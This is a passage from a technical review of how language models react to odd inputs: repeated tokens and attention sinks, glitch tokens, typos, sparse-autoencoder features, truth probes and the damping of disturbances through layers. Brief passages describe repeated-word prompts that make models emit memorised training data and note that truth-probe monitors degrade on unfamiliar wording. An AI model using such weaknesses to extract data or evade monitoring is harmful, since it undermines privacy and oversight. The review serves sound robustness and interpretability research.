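Yona and colleagues call the side effects negligible, which is fair for Llama 2, whose scores on five benchmarks changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 points. Llama 1's score fell by 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, and changed little on the other four. Mistral's scores fell by between 0.48 and 1.11 points on all five. Some side effects are expected because full stops and newlines can also develop massive activations in normal use, and the patch suppresses those too. The patch also leaves the first attention block's error in place and only stops the sink neuron from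 responding to it.

These are all older models without gates on their attention output, so the results may not apply to newer designs with weak sinks. Security testers check for the failure because the unrelated text can include memorised training data. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b passed 254 of 256 trials.

Repetition can change a model's predictions long before a word has been repeated hundreds of times. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, put up to 30 copies of a noun at the start of a text and measured how probable the model found the same noun later on. Immediately after the run of copies, the noun became more probable with each extra copy until the effect levelled off. In 12 of 13 models, its average probability in a new sentence after the run rose at first but fell again before 30 copies. In Qwen2.5-14B, it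 fell from 0.223 after three copies to 0.065 after 30. Wang prefers to cite a drop that appears in all 13 models, but the average curves are better evidence because that drop is measured from each word's own peak to its probability at 30 copies, so it can never be negative. Wang doesn't claim that the sink circuit is responsible.

### Tokens that the model hardly saw

A single token can also cause problems if it rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. Developers usually choose the tokeniser's vocabulary before they train the model, often using different text. A string that was common in the tokeniser's text may therefore be almost absent from the model's training data, so training barely changes its token's embedding (its vector in the lookup table). Researchers call such tokens glitch tokens when they produce strange behaviour.

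The name "glitch token" dates from 2023, when Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave oddly. The programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-4 read " davidjl", a single token, as "jndl" or "JDL". The string may come from the name of a Reddit user who posted 163,477 times in a forum devoted to counting. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analysed 7,895 glitch tokens and used their tendency to cluster in embedding space to find more.

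Code is another source of under-trained tokens. *From Where Words Come* (2026) attributes 44 percent of those studied in StarCoder2, a model for programming, to variable names and their parts. The tokeniser had learned them from a few large repositories, so limiting the weight of any one repository should prevent many of them.

### Why the embeddings stay undeveloped

At each training step, the lookup table's entry for a token receives a correction only if the token occurs in the text. Without one, the embedding stays at its random starting value, unless weight decay shrinks it:

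final norm = starting norm × (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ)…(1 − η_Tλ)

Here η is the learning rate at each of the T steps and λ is the strength of the decay. At a learning rate of 0.0004 and a decay of 0.1, one step shrinks the vector by only 0.004 percent, but training can take a million steps. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, tested the formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, whose training text is public. According to the formula, an unused embedding should shrink to between 2 and 5 trillionths of its starting norm under that model's training schedule. They found 250 embeddings with norms of 3.2 to 3.5 trillionths, and none of the corresponding tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text. Every token that did occur had an embedding norm between 0.11 and 0.60.

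Unused embeddings keep a normal size in models that use the same table to read tokens and to score them as predictions, because every prediction during training adjusts the scores of all tokens, including those absent from the text. Liu and colleagues searched 291 open model repositories for tokens that ordinary text could trigger and whose embeddings had norms below one millionth. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 repositories with separate tables and in none of the 101 with a shared table.

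An embedding can have a normal size and still not be useful. Google's Gemma 3 models use one table for input and output embeddings, and have 99 deliberately unused tokens. In the smallest pretrained model, *To See the Unseen* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.79 between unused tokens, compared with 0.06 between used ones. Training the model's predictions pushes the embeddings of all absent tokens in much the same direction, which makes them hard to tell apart. A model fine-tuned on reasoning problems needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90 percent accuracy when the symbols were unused tokens, compared with 500 when they were adjectives or letters.

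### What the model receives

Normalisation can hide the small norm of an untouched embedding. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* that untouched embeddings in Qwen3.8-27B have a norm of about 0.23, compared with a median of 0.93 for ordinary ones. Normalisation gives both nearly the same length, so for an untouched token the first block receives a vector of ordinary length that points in an arbitrary direction.

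Embeddings that have decayed almost to zero stay tiny even after normalisation, because it adds a small constant before dividing. Liu and colleagues show that attention in a transformer's first layer then brings in enough from earlier tokens to restore a normal scale, unless the token is the first in the text. The resulting vector has an ordinary norm, which hides the decay, but it carries the context and almost nothing about the token itself.

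Some newer models replace attention in many layers with a running summary of the text, and multiply what they read from it by a gate. If that gate closes completely when the current vector is zero, no context is added and the vector stays tiny through several layers, which makes training extremely sensitive to that token's embedding. In Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, Liu and colleagues found corrections so large that they overflowed the number format and wiped out about a fifth of the training updates on Telugu text. The sigmoid gates that Qiu and colleagues added to attention are half open at zero, so they should not block the context this way.

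### Finding glitch tokens in current models

Embedding norms can reveal tokens that never occurred in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), by Land and Bartolo, made the first comprehensive analysis of this kind. Later studies use as a baseline the norms of embedding rows that no text can reach. With this baseline, Zhang and colleagues found that 13 of the 256 single-byte tokens were untrained in each of four recent models, and these were the 13 byte values that cannot occur in valid UTF-8 text. The other byte tokens were well trained, so a rare character that the tokeniser splits into bytes need not be a problem. Norms give only a rough idea of how often a token occurred, because they stop rising above a certain frequency.

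Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used the embeddings of OpenAI's open model to look for glitch tokens in GPT-5, which has the same tokeniser. About 936 of some 200,000 tokens had very low norms, but many junk phrases from gambling and adult websites had unusually high norms, which weight decay can't explain. Asked to repeat an Abkhaz word meaning "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The similar meanings suggest that the model had learned something about the word, but not how to write it.

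Testing behaviour finds far more failures. Tang, Qi and colleagues (*GlitchPatch*, 2026) asked ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. The models failed at least one task on 11.9 to 19.5 percent of tokens. Many of these tokens are probably not under-trained, since a model can miscount the letters of a word that appeared often in its training data. Tang and colleagues also cite Claude Opus 5 as a current example of such failures, but the post they cite, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a prompt of ordinary words that seems to introduce text that is missing. The post suggests that the model is just trying to supply that text.

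The failures can still affect practical tasks. In one example from Tang and colleagues, a model correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons but mistook the single token "fortawesome" for a game about building forts. In five models, 70.7 percent of sampled glitch tokens caused an error in at least one of three tasks: answering a question about the string, copying it or completing code that contained it.

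Their remedy replaces each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, testing several splits and keeping the best. It fixed 85 percent of the failures on average. Splitting a word of course makes it easier to spell and count, but the method also fixed 82 percent of the tokens that had failed the repetition task. This is good evidence that the fault is often in the token's own embedding, since the model can handle the same text when it is split into familiar tokens.

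### A misfiring circuit and an unreadable vector

A repeated word usually has a well-trained embedding, and the model can process it in any ordinary sentence. The model fails on a run of copies because a working circuit treats the run as the start of a text. With a glitch token, the model can fail the first time the token appears, because it never learned to use that token's embedding.

A monitor that checks norms after the second layer could catch many repeated words, but it would probably miss glitch tokens, whose vectors have an ordinary size by then. Developers can instead test the whole vocabulary for glitch tokens before they release a model, but they can't list every sequence that might set off a sink.

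The two problems also need different repairs. For repeated words, holding one neuron at its normal value can be enough, because the information about the word was there before the sink overwhelmed it. A glitch token may have little information to recover. Tang and colleagues found that *GlitchProber* (2024), which corrects activations in the middle layers, fixed only 25 percent of failures, while their own method, which rewrites the embedding, fixed 58 percent.

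## Typos, noise and unfamiliar wording

Most unusual inputs are much milder than a glitch token or a thousand copies of one word. People swap letters, hit the wrong key and phrase familiar facts in odd ways.

### How a typo changes the tokens

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give the example of "young", a single token that becomes two, "you" and "neg", when a typo adds one letter to make "youneg". The vectors for these two tokens are unrelated to age. Other typos keep the number of tokens the same but produce a different word, as when "from" becomes "form".

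The model then has to rebuild the word from its pieces. It must do the same for correctly spelled rare words, which usually span several tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes two steps in the early layers. Attention first brings in a signal from the preceding fragments, and the feed-forward block then combines that signal with the current fragment's vector. The study splits words that normally form one token and measures how close the resulting activation is to the one for the whole word. This measure can count some successes as failures, because a different activation might work just as well for later layers.

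*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports a harsher test, in which models received text split into single characters. All of them still recovered a substantial share of the ordinary word tokens in their activations. The true share may be lower, because the measure counts a word even if it appears at the wrong place in the text.

These texts were oddly split but correctly spelled, whereas a typo often changes both the splitting and the letters. To separate the two effects, Tsuji and colleagues asked models to name a word from its dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", and kept only definitions that each model answered correctly. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the token that mattered most for the answer. They compared typos such as "you / neg" with splits such as "y / oung", which has the same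 number of tokens but no error.

To find out which neurons respond to the error itself, they gave each neuron a score:

Δ = s(typo) − max(s(clean), s(split))

Here s is the neuron's average value at the altered words and just before and within the answer. They called the 0.5 percent of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons" and set them to zero. For comparison, they did the same with a random 0.5 percent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three sizes of Google's Gemma 2:

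| Model | Text | All neurons | Without random neurons | Without typo neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | clean | 100 | 98 | 84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | one typo | 86 | 87 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | clean | 100 | 99 | 93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | one typo | 93 | 96 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | clean | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| Gemma 2 27B | one typo | 95 | 94 | 91 |

Larger models handle typos better, but none of the three models corrects all of them. The name "typo neurons" is misleading, because removing these neurons hurts performance on clean text at least as much as on misspelled text. They probably help assemble words in any text, which typos make harder.

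In Gemma 2, many of these neurons are in the early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 have many in the late layers. All three families also have many in the middle, where the model can draw on the wider context. A model may therefore still be correcting a typo long after the first few layers.

### A model that had never seen a typo

Suresh and colleagues removed the effect of splitting by using single characters as tokens, so a typo that keeps the word's length leaves all the other tokens in place. Their small model has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and they trained it on 650 million tokens of the typo-free children's stories. To make typos, they swapped neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one from a nearby key or changed capitals, with at most one error per word.

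They also trained an SAE for each layer on activations from the same clean stories. Using 50 new stories and 50 random patterns of typos, they counted how many different features became active at least once in a text. The count rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30 percent more features were active at layer 6 than for the clean stories.

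The 30 percent increase could occur even if no activation needed more features, because typos can make the activations within a story more varied. Suppose a text has two tokens, each with ten active features. If the tokens share all ten, the text has 10 distinct features, and if they share only seven, it has 13.

Unfamiliar style had a similar effect. Suresh and colleagues also computed an "energy score", which combines the SAE's reconstruction error with the activity of rarely used features. Higher scores indicate more unusual input. The score averaged 528 for the children's stories used in training, 558 for modern poetry, 569 for stories with half their words misspelled and 600 for correctly spelled Shakespeare.

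### Typos in test questions

Suresh and colleagues next put typos into MMLU questions, leaving numbers and instructions unchanged. Some models may have seen MMLU during training, so the researchers repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini on MMLU-CF, a version designed to avoid this contamination.

| Model | Test | Words with typos | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
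| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 5% | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU | 5% | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU | 75% | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | MMLU | 5% | 91.3% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-CF | 75% | 53.7% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU-CF | 75% | 65.3% | 59.5% |

The first few typos cause most of the drop in MMLU scores. At a rate of 5 percent, a 20-word question contains one typo on average, and GPT-4o mini lost 7 points. Raising the rate to 75 percent lowered its score by only another 6. This is hard to reconcile with the feature count in the small model, which rose steadily with the number of typos.

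Memorisation could explain part of the difference. If a model has seen a question during training, changing one word may be enough to stop it matching the memorised text. The results on MMLU-CF fit this explanation. With typos in 75 percent of words, GPT-4o mini lost 6 points on MMLU-CF and 13 on MMLU. The two tests contain different questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of memorisation, but the smaller losses on MMLU-CF are probably a better guide to how typos affect comprehension.

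GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering, lost about 5 points even though most of its reasoning suggested that it had detected the typo. Detecting a typo is evidently not enough to undo its effect. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so these losses may overstate the effect on current models.

Feature counts also rose in Llama 3.1 8B, by up to 10 percent on MMLU-CF. Accuracy fell as the count rose, but the added typos could have caused both changes, so the extra features may not have caused any of the wrong answers.

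### Do the extra features belong to the model?

Suresh and colleagues conclude that typos lead models to infer "spurious concepts". However, their SAE learned to describe ordinary activations. If typos produce activations unlike those, the extra features may appear because the SAE describes them poorly, and may reveal nothing about how the language model works.

This is a serious possibility because of how an SAE works. Each feature switches on when the activation's projection onto the feature's direction passes a threshold. Suppose an SAE has 4,096 features, of which 50 are on, and a disturbance flips 1 percent of the features that are on and 1 percent of those that are off. About 40 features switch on and at most one switches off, so the count nearly doubles even if the disturbance is meaningless. Real disturbances won't flip both groups at the same rate, but because so many features are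 off, the count is more likely to rise than fall.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) argues that training for good reconstruction does not guarantee how features behave on unfamiliar inputs. Features can also miss information in familiar inputs. On Imagenette, a small collection of photographs, a classifier that used the original activations reached an F1 score of 0.998, where 1 means no missed or false detections. The best combination of features from a ReLU SAE, the type that Suresh and colleagues use, reached 0.752. The comparison is not quite fair, because the classifier had more help from labelled examples.

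The number of active features is not a reliable count of concepts either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of four SAE designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Three designs reproduced about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features, with one recovering 3 of the 3,200. The fourth recovered nearly all the true features, but only 43 percent in a more realistic setting. None of the four was the plain ReLU design.

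Suresh and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They treat the features together as a description of the activation, and a longer description as a sign that the activation is unusual, so no single feature has to stand for a real concept. They also trained SAEs from three other random starting points and got nearly identical results. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular SAE, but the main objection remains because the new SAEs also learned only from clean stories.

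The argument also assumes that the SAE reconstructs ordinary activations well, which a high share of explained variance doesn't guarantee. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations can put up to 99.9 percent of the variance along one direction. An SAE can then explain 99.96 percent of the total variance while missing a third of the variance in all other directions.

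Suresh and colleagues made a more helpful comparison without an SAE. They measured the Mahalanobis distance of layer 6 activations from those for clean text, which gives more weight to movement in directions where ordinary activations vary little. They then used the AUC to test how well this distance separated misspelled stories from clean ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen misspelled story scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.76 with typos in 20 percent of words and 0.98 with typos in 80 percent, which shows that the activations themselves move and the disturbance is not an artifact of the SAE.

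The energy score separated the stories slightly better, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.999. But at the lower typo rate, its correlation with the Mahalanobis distance was only −0.07. The SAE must be responding to something the distance doesn't capture, which could be a subtle change in the language model or the SAE's own error.

A fine-tuning experiment gives some support to the first explanation. Suresh and colleagues sorted misspelled stories into ten groups by energy score and trained a copy of the small model on each group. The groups above the 70th percentile reduced the model's final prediction error on misspelled text by about 3 percent more than the lowest group did. Sorting by Mahalanobis distance gave a difference of less than 2 percent. They used the SAE only to choose the stories, so its score must capture something about what the model still had to learn. But the score includes reconstruction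 error, so this does not show that the extra features are meaningful. They also fine-tuned Llama to bring its features back towards normal, which improved its answers on noisy transcripts, but almost as much on clean text.

The word "spurious" is harder to justify, because some of the extra features may correctly indicate that a word is misspelled. This is unlikely in the small model, which had no typos in its training data, but quite possible in Llama, whose SAE was trained on real chatbot conversations that must contain many typos. A better test would be to train an SAE on both clean and misspelled text, remove the extra features from the activations and see whether accuracy recovers. The evidence so far supports the claim that typos push activations away from their usual region, but not that the model works with more concepts.

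### Separating true statements from false ones

Haller and colleagues avoided this problem by training new probes on each kind of altered statement and testing them on other statements altered in the same way. A low score therefore can't be explained by the probe having been trained only on ordinary activations.

The tests covered ten Llama, OLMo and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of statements. The versions with typos had one to five character edits per statement. Punctuation noise added a stray mark every 25 characters at its mildest and every 5 at its strongest. Other versions used the inverted word order of the Star Wars character Yoda, negation, or machine translation into French and Spanish.

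The probes used the activation at the statement's last token. For Llama 3.1 8B, their AUC on simple unaltered statements was at least 0.96, so true and false were almost completely separable. Haller and colleagues then fitted a line through the AUCs for the altered versions, plotted against average perplexity. These are the slopes for five of the models, using a non-linear probe:

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
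|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

The paper calls these slopes standardised, but they can't be standardised in the usual sense, because a standardised slope with a single predictor always lies between −1 and 1. The values make sense as percentage points of AUC per unit of perplexity. On that reading, a rise of 10 in perplexity would lower the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B by about 4 points on the simple statements and 18 on MMLU.

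The surprising result that the largest model is the least robust may depend on measuring losses per unit of perplexity. Haller and colleagues measured perplexity separately for each model, and larger models usually predict text better, so the same alterations may raise their perplexity by less. A loss of 10 points gives a slope of −0.5 if perplexity rises by 20, but −2 if it rises by 5. The table therefore doesn't show that larger models are less robust. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the simple statements were correct, the slope was less steep for the 70-billion-parameter model (−0.37) than for the 8-billion-parameter one (−0.64).

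The same problem affects their comparison of topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, professional medicine had the steepest slope of any MMLU topic, at −2.25, compared with −0.57 for sociology. But medicine also had the lowest perplexity, about 5 compared with 16 for sociology, and its slope could be steep because the range of perplexity was narrow. Haller and colleagues suggest that more training text on a topic may not make its representation more robust, but these slopes are weak evidence for that.

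They also claim that the decline occurs in every model, which is too strong. For Gemma 3 4B on the simple statements, the slope of −0.07 has a standard error of 0.07, so it can't be distinguished from zero. On MMLU, neither Gemma model shows a reliable decline.

Perplexity doesn't explain all the effects of altering the text. Translation hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity but reduced the probes' AUC more than the other alterations did. Negation changed neither perplexity nor AUC, but it made the model's direct answers less accurate.

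Some of the loss may come from the altered statements themselves. Five character edits can make the key name in a short statement unrecognizable, so that no reader could judge whether the statement is true. This doesn't explain why inverting the word order also reduced the AUC, since inversion keeps every word. Haller and colleagues also chose the layer for each probe using unaltered statements. If a model needs more layers to repair a typo, as the late neurons found by Tsuji and colleagues suggest for Llama, a probe at a later layer might detect truth more easily.

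The results are still good evidence that unfamiliar wording makes truth harder to read from the usual place in Llama and OLMo models. A monitor that relies on a truth probe could therefore lose accuracy on such wording, and retraining it on similar text would not fully solve the problem.

### Predictable sentences across models

Different models also represent a sentence more similarly when its wording is familiar. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, compared how models represent the same sentences. Because the entries of two models' vectors don't correspond, the researchers first rotated each model's activations to match a shared average as closely as possible, which preserves the distances between that model's activations. They then scored each new sentence by the average cosine similarity between the models' vectors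 for it.

The sentences were all six words long and came from a varied set of 1,500. Plain descriptions of everyday scenes produced the most similar vectors, while technical statements, fragments and text from websites produced the least similar. Saha and colleagues measured predictability by the probability that GPT-2 XL gives each sentence. After accounting for other properties, including how common and how plausible the sentence seemed to people, this probability had an average partial correlation of 0.19 with agreement across four groups of models.

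Predictability was the strongest single factor, but its correlation of 0.19 corresponds to only about 4 percent of the remaining variation. How common the wording seemed had almost no separate effect (0.04). Plausibility had a negative effect (−0.13), so more plausible sentences did not produce more agreement once predictability was taken into account.

Several models could represent a sentence in the same wrong way, so agreement between models doesn't show that any one of them is stable. Saha and colleagues also compared different sentences, so their result doesn't show the effect of adding a typo to one. The result does fit the pattern in Llama and OLMo, where true and false statements are easiest to separate when the wording is familiar.

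Their method may also have a weakness like that of the SAE, because the rotations come from a limited set of examples. In a check with images, Saha and colleagues left out a whole category when they computed the rotations. The agreement scores for that category were then largely unrelated to its scores when it was included. Some of the disagreement on odd sentences may therefore come from poor alignment.

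## How a disturbance grows or fades through the layers

A typo or an odd phrase changes a few vectors at the start of the computation, and dozens of layers can then cancel the change, pass it on or enlarge it. The result depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, so a small change in the activations can ruin an answer that a much larger change in another direction would leave intact.

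### Displacement and gain

To follow a disturbance, researchers run a model on an ordinary text and on an altered version, then compare the activations at the same place, usually the last token of the prompt. Let h be the activation for the ordinary text and h′ the one for the altered text. The displacement δ at layer ℓ, and the gain from layer a to a later layer b, are:

δ_ℓ = h′_ℓ − h_ℓ

gain = ‖δ_b‖ / ‖δ_a‖

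The disturbance has grown if the gain is above 1 and shrunk if it is below 1. If every block between the two layers adds the same vector for both texts, the gain is exactly 1, so a disturbance fades only if some later block responds to it.

The gain alone can mislead, because ordinary activations also get longer through the layers. A disturbance can therefore grow in length and still have less effect on the blocks that receive it. Suppose a typo turns (3, 4) into (3, 5) at an early layer, and (30, 40) into (30, 43) at a late one. The change grows from length 1 to length 3, a gain of 3, but it turns the early vector by about 6 degrees and the late one by only about 2. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, measured activations for 10 million tokens, mainly in the small Pythia models, and found that the average norm rises through the layers.

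### What normalisation does to a disturbance

Angles matter because each block reads a normalised vector. Leaving aside the learned factors for each channel, the normalisation step is:

N(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Let ĥ = h/‖h‖ be the vector of norm 1 that points the same way as h. A small disturbance δ changes the norm by about ĥ · δ, its projection onto h. The factor that the step applies therefore changes too:

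1 / ‖h + δ‖ ≈ (1 / ‖h‖) · (1 − ĥ · δ / ‖h‖)

Multiplying this by √d (h + δ), and dropping the terms that contain δ twice, gives the change in what the block reads:

N(h + δ) − N(h) ≈ (√d / ‖h‖) · (δ − (ĥ · δ) ĥ)

The bracket removes the part of δ that lies along h, since that part only changes the vector's length. The step then scales what remains by √d/‖h‖, so the same δ changes the block's input less when the activation is longer.

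A disturbance of length 5 at right angles to h turns it by about 3 degrees if h has norm 100, and by about 27 degrees if h has norm 10. In a model with 4,096 channels, where √d is 64, the disturbance changes the normalised vector by 3.2 in the first case. The formula gives 32 for the second, but the exact figure is 29 because the disturbance is no longer small relative to h. Normalisation therefore shrinks the disturbance when h has norm 100 and makes it almost six times as large when h has norm 10. The protection from a large norm is strongest for tokens with massive activations, whose norms are very large.

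The residual stream still carries the full displacement, however, so a later block can respond to a disturbance that an earlier one barely registered.

### Layers that oppose the layer before

For a small disturbance δ, the change in a layer's output is approximately Jδ, where J is a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian. Adding this change to the original disturbance gives δ + Jδ after the layer. If J multiplies δ by a number λ, the new disturbance is (1 + λ)δ. The layer erases the disturbance if λ is −1, leaves it unchanged if λ is 0 and enlarges it by half if λ is 0.5.

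In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers often partly undo what the previous layer added to the residual stream. They compared the vectors added by neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the cosine similarity averaged about −0.2. They did not find this effect in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. The effect is learned during training, since in OLMo 7B it was absent after 5 percent of training and had begun to appear by 21 percent.

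To check that the next layer responds to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion to that contribution. In each of 50 cases of opposition, they then examined the 50 directions along which the contribution was largest. The values of λ clustered near −1 and near 0.5, so the next layer erased some directions and strengthened others. These 50 directions cover only a little over 15 percent of the contribution's variance, so it is less certain how the next layer treats the rest.

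The values of λ also leave out part of the response. Patrawala and colleagues averaged J with its transpose, which preserves how far a layer pushes back along a disturbance but discards any sideways push. Suppose J turns the disturbance (1, 0) into (−0.5, 2). The layer cancels half of the original disturbance, and the averaged matrix can give λ = −0.5 in every direction. But adding J's output to the original disturbance gives (0.5, 2), which is about twice as long as the original.

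### Compensation after damage

Experiments that deliberately damage a model also provide evidence that later layers restrain disturbances. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could therefore have explained the compensation.

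The repair is incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B on a million tokens, replacing the output of one attention head at a time. The model partly compensated for the change to many heads in the later layers, even in the last layer, which has no attention or feed-forward block after it. Normalisation can help explain this. If removing a head's output cuts the length of the final vector from 100 to 90, the last normalisation step makes everything that remains about 11 percent larger than it would have been with the head in place.

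Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair involves no backup at all. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). (This λ is the strength of a signal, not a property of J.) They then measured how much later units contributed to the verdict:

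contribution = own part + γλ

A unit with a negative γ counteracts the signal. If its own part is 1 and its γ is −2, it contributes −1 when the signal is normal and +1 when the signal is neutral. A researcher who only compared the intact model with the damaged one would think that a backup had switched on, although the unit responds to the signal by the same linear rule in both.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their weights favoured or suppressed words about truth, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two intermediate strengths fairly well, though the researchers acknowledge that another smooth curve might also fit. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response they examined, so it can't be the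 main cause in this task.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports two changes in Pythia-410M after researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text. Other heads that normally suppress copying weakened almost to zero, which fits the idea that weaker opposition helps compensate for the loss. Separate backup heads also contributed more. The backup heads did not do this when the researchers cut only the direct connection from those ten heads to later ones, so at least some of the compensation must depend on an indirect route.

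A component that acts as a counterweight reduces a signal in proportion to the signal's strength, whether or not the signal is correct. It can therefore damp a disturbance without detecting an error, but it also damps useful information. It acts only on disturbances along the directions it reads, and an unusual input may move the activations in other directions.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, replaced or misspelled words in questions put to models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, then restored the original activations at chosen tokens and layers. In early layers, restoring activations at the altered words had the largest effect on the answer. In later layers, restoring them at the unaltered words mattered more, and near the end nearly all the effect was at the last token. Attention had spread the effects of the damage to other tokens, so repairing only the misspelled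 word's vector at a late layer would not have undone them.

In a small ten-layer model trained only on undamaged number sequences, the altered positions had about 20 times the effect of the others at the first layer, but by the fourth or fifth layer the others had the larger effect. Removing all eight attention heads from a single layer hardly changed accuracy, averaged over layers. Recovery in this model therefore doesn't seem to depend on any one layer, though the average could hide a layer that matters more than the rest.

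### Stable regions

A disturbance that grows smoothly would be easy to anticipate, but a model's response can also be flat for a while and then change suddenly. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded the last token's activation after the first layer, A for one prompt and B for the other. They then ran the model on the first prompt but replaced A with a mixture of the two. With F as the last layer's activation at that token, they measured how far the result moved:

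d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Here α runs from 0, which leaves A unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with B. For prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very", d stayed nearly flat at first, rose steeply around the middle and flattened again. It would have risen in a straight line if the model had responded in proportion. A disturbance that covers 40 percent of the distance from A to B may therefore have little effect, while one that covers 60 percent changes the prediction.

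Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training, while untrained models gave almost straight lines. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

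The regions may be less general than they appear. The mixtures are artificial, and the researchers changed only the last token's vector, while the earlier tokens kept their activations from the first prompt. After one layer, that vector probably still mostly represents the last word, so the jump may reflect a switch between two words rather than two whole texts. When Janiak and colleagues made the change after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump.

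For similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curves were nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that both activations probably lie in the same region. But they divided each curve by its own final value, so a curve's shape alone doesn't show whether the total change was small.

A later experiment by Garg and Beck partly supports the idea of boundaries. They moved the last token's activation a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the way from its value on the clean prompt to its value on the damaged one. At each point, they compared the actual change in the right answer's score with a straight-line prediction from the slope at the start. Near the end of the model, the prediction error for the full move was 6 to 8 times as large when the model had failed as when it had recovered. At a quarter of the way, the difference in error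 was small.

Garg and Beck attribute the growing gap to stronger curvature in the failed cases, and argue that larger displacements can't explain it. Their argument doesn't quite work, because if curvature alone caused the errors, they would grow with the square of the step in both groups and the ratio between the groups would stay the same. A growing ratio suggests something more abrupt, such as crossing a boundary. Larger displacements could still explain that, since they could move a failed case across a boundary that a smaller displacement wouldn't reach.

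### Predicting which answers will fail

A disturbance is more dangerous if the model was already unsure of its answer. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, combined three measurements to predict when rewording a question would turn a right answer into a wrong one. The first is the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one, measured on the original question. The others are the displacement at a late layer and the gain from there to a slightly later layer. A fitted formula turns them into a risk:

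log-odds of failure = β₀ + β₁ · margin + β₂ · displacement + β₃ · gain

A larger margin lowers the risk, while a larger displacement or gain raises it. The researchers took 500 MMLU questions that an existing benchmark had already reworded in six ways, for example by adding irrelevant remarks, and kept those that the model had answered correctly in their original form. They tested each formula on questions and a type of rewriting that they had not used to fit it:

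| Model | Layers | Wrong answers after rewriting | AUC, margin only | AUC, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 52 to 54 of 64 | 193 of 2,394 | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38 to 45 of 60 | 185 of 2,568 | 0.787 | 0.910 |

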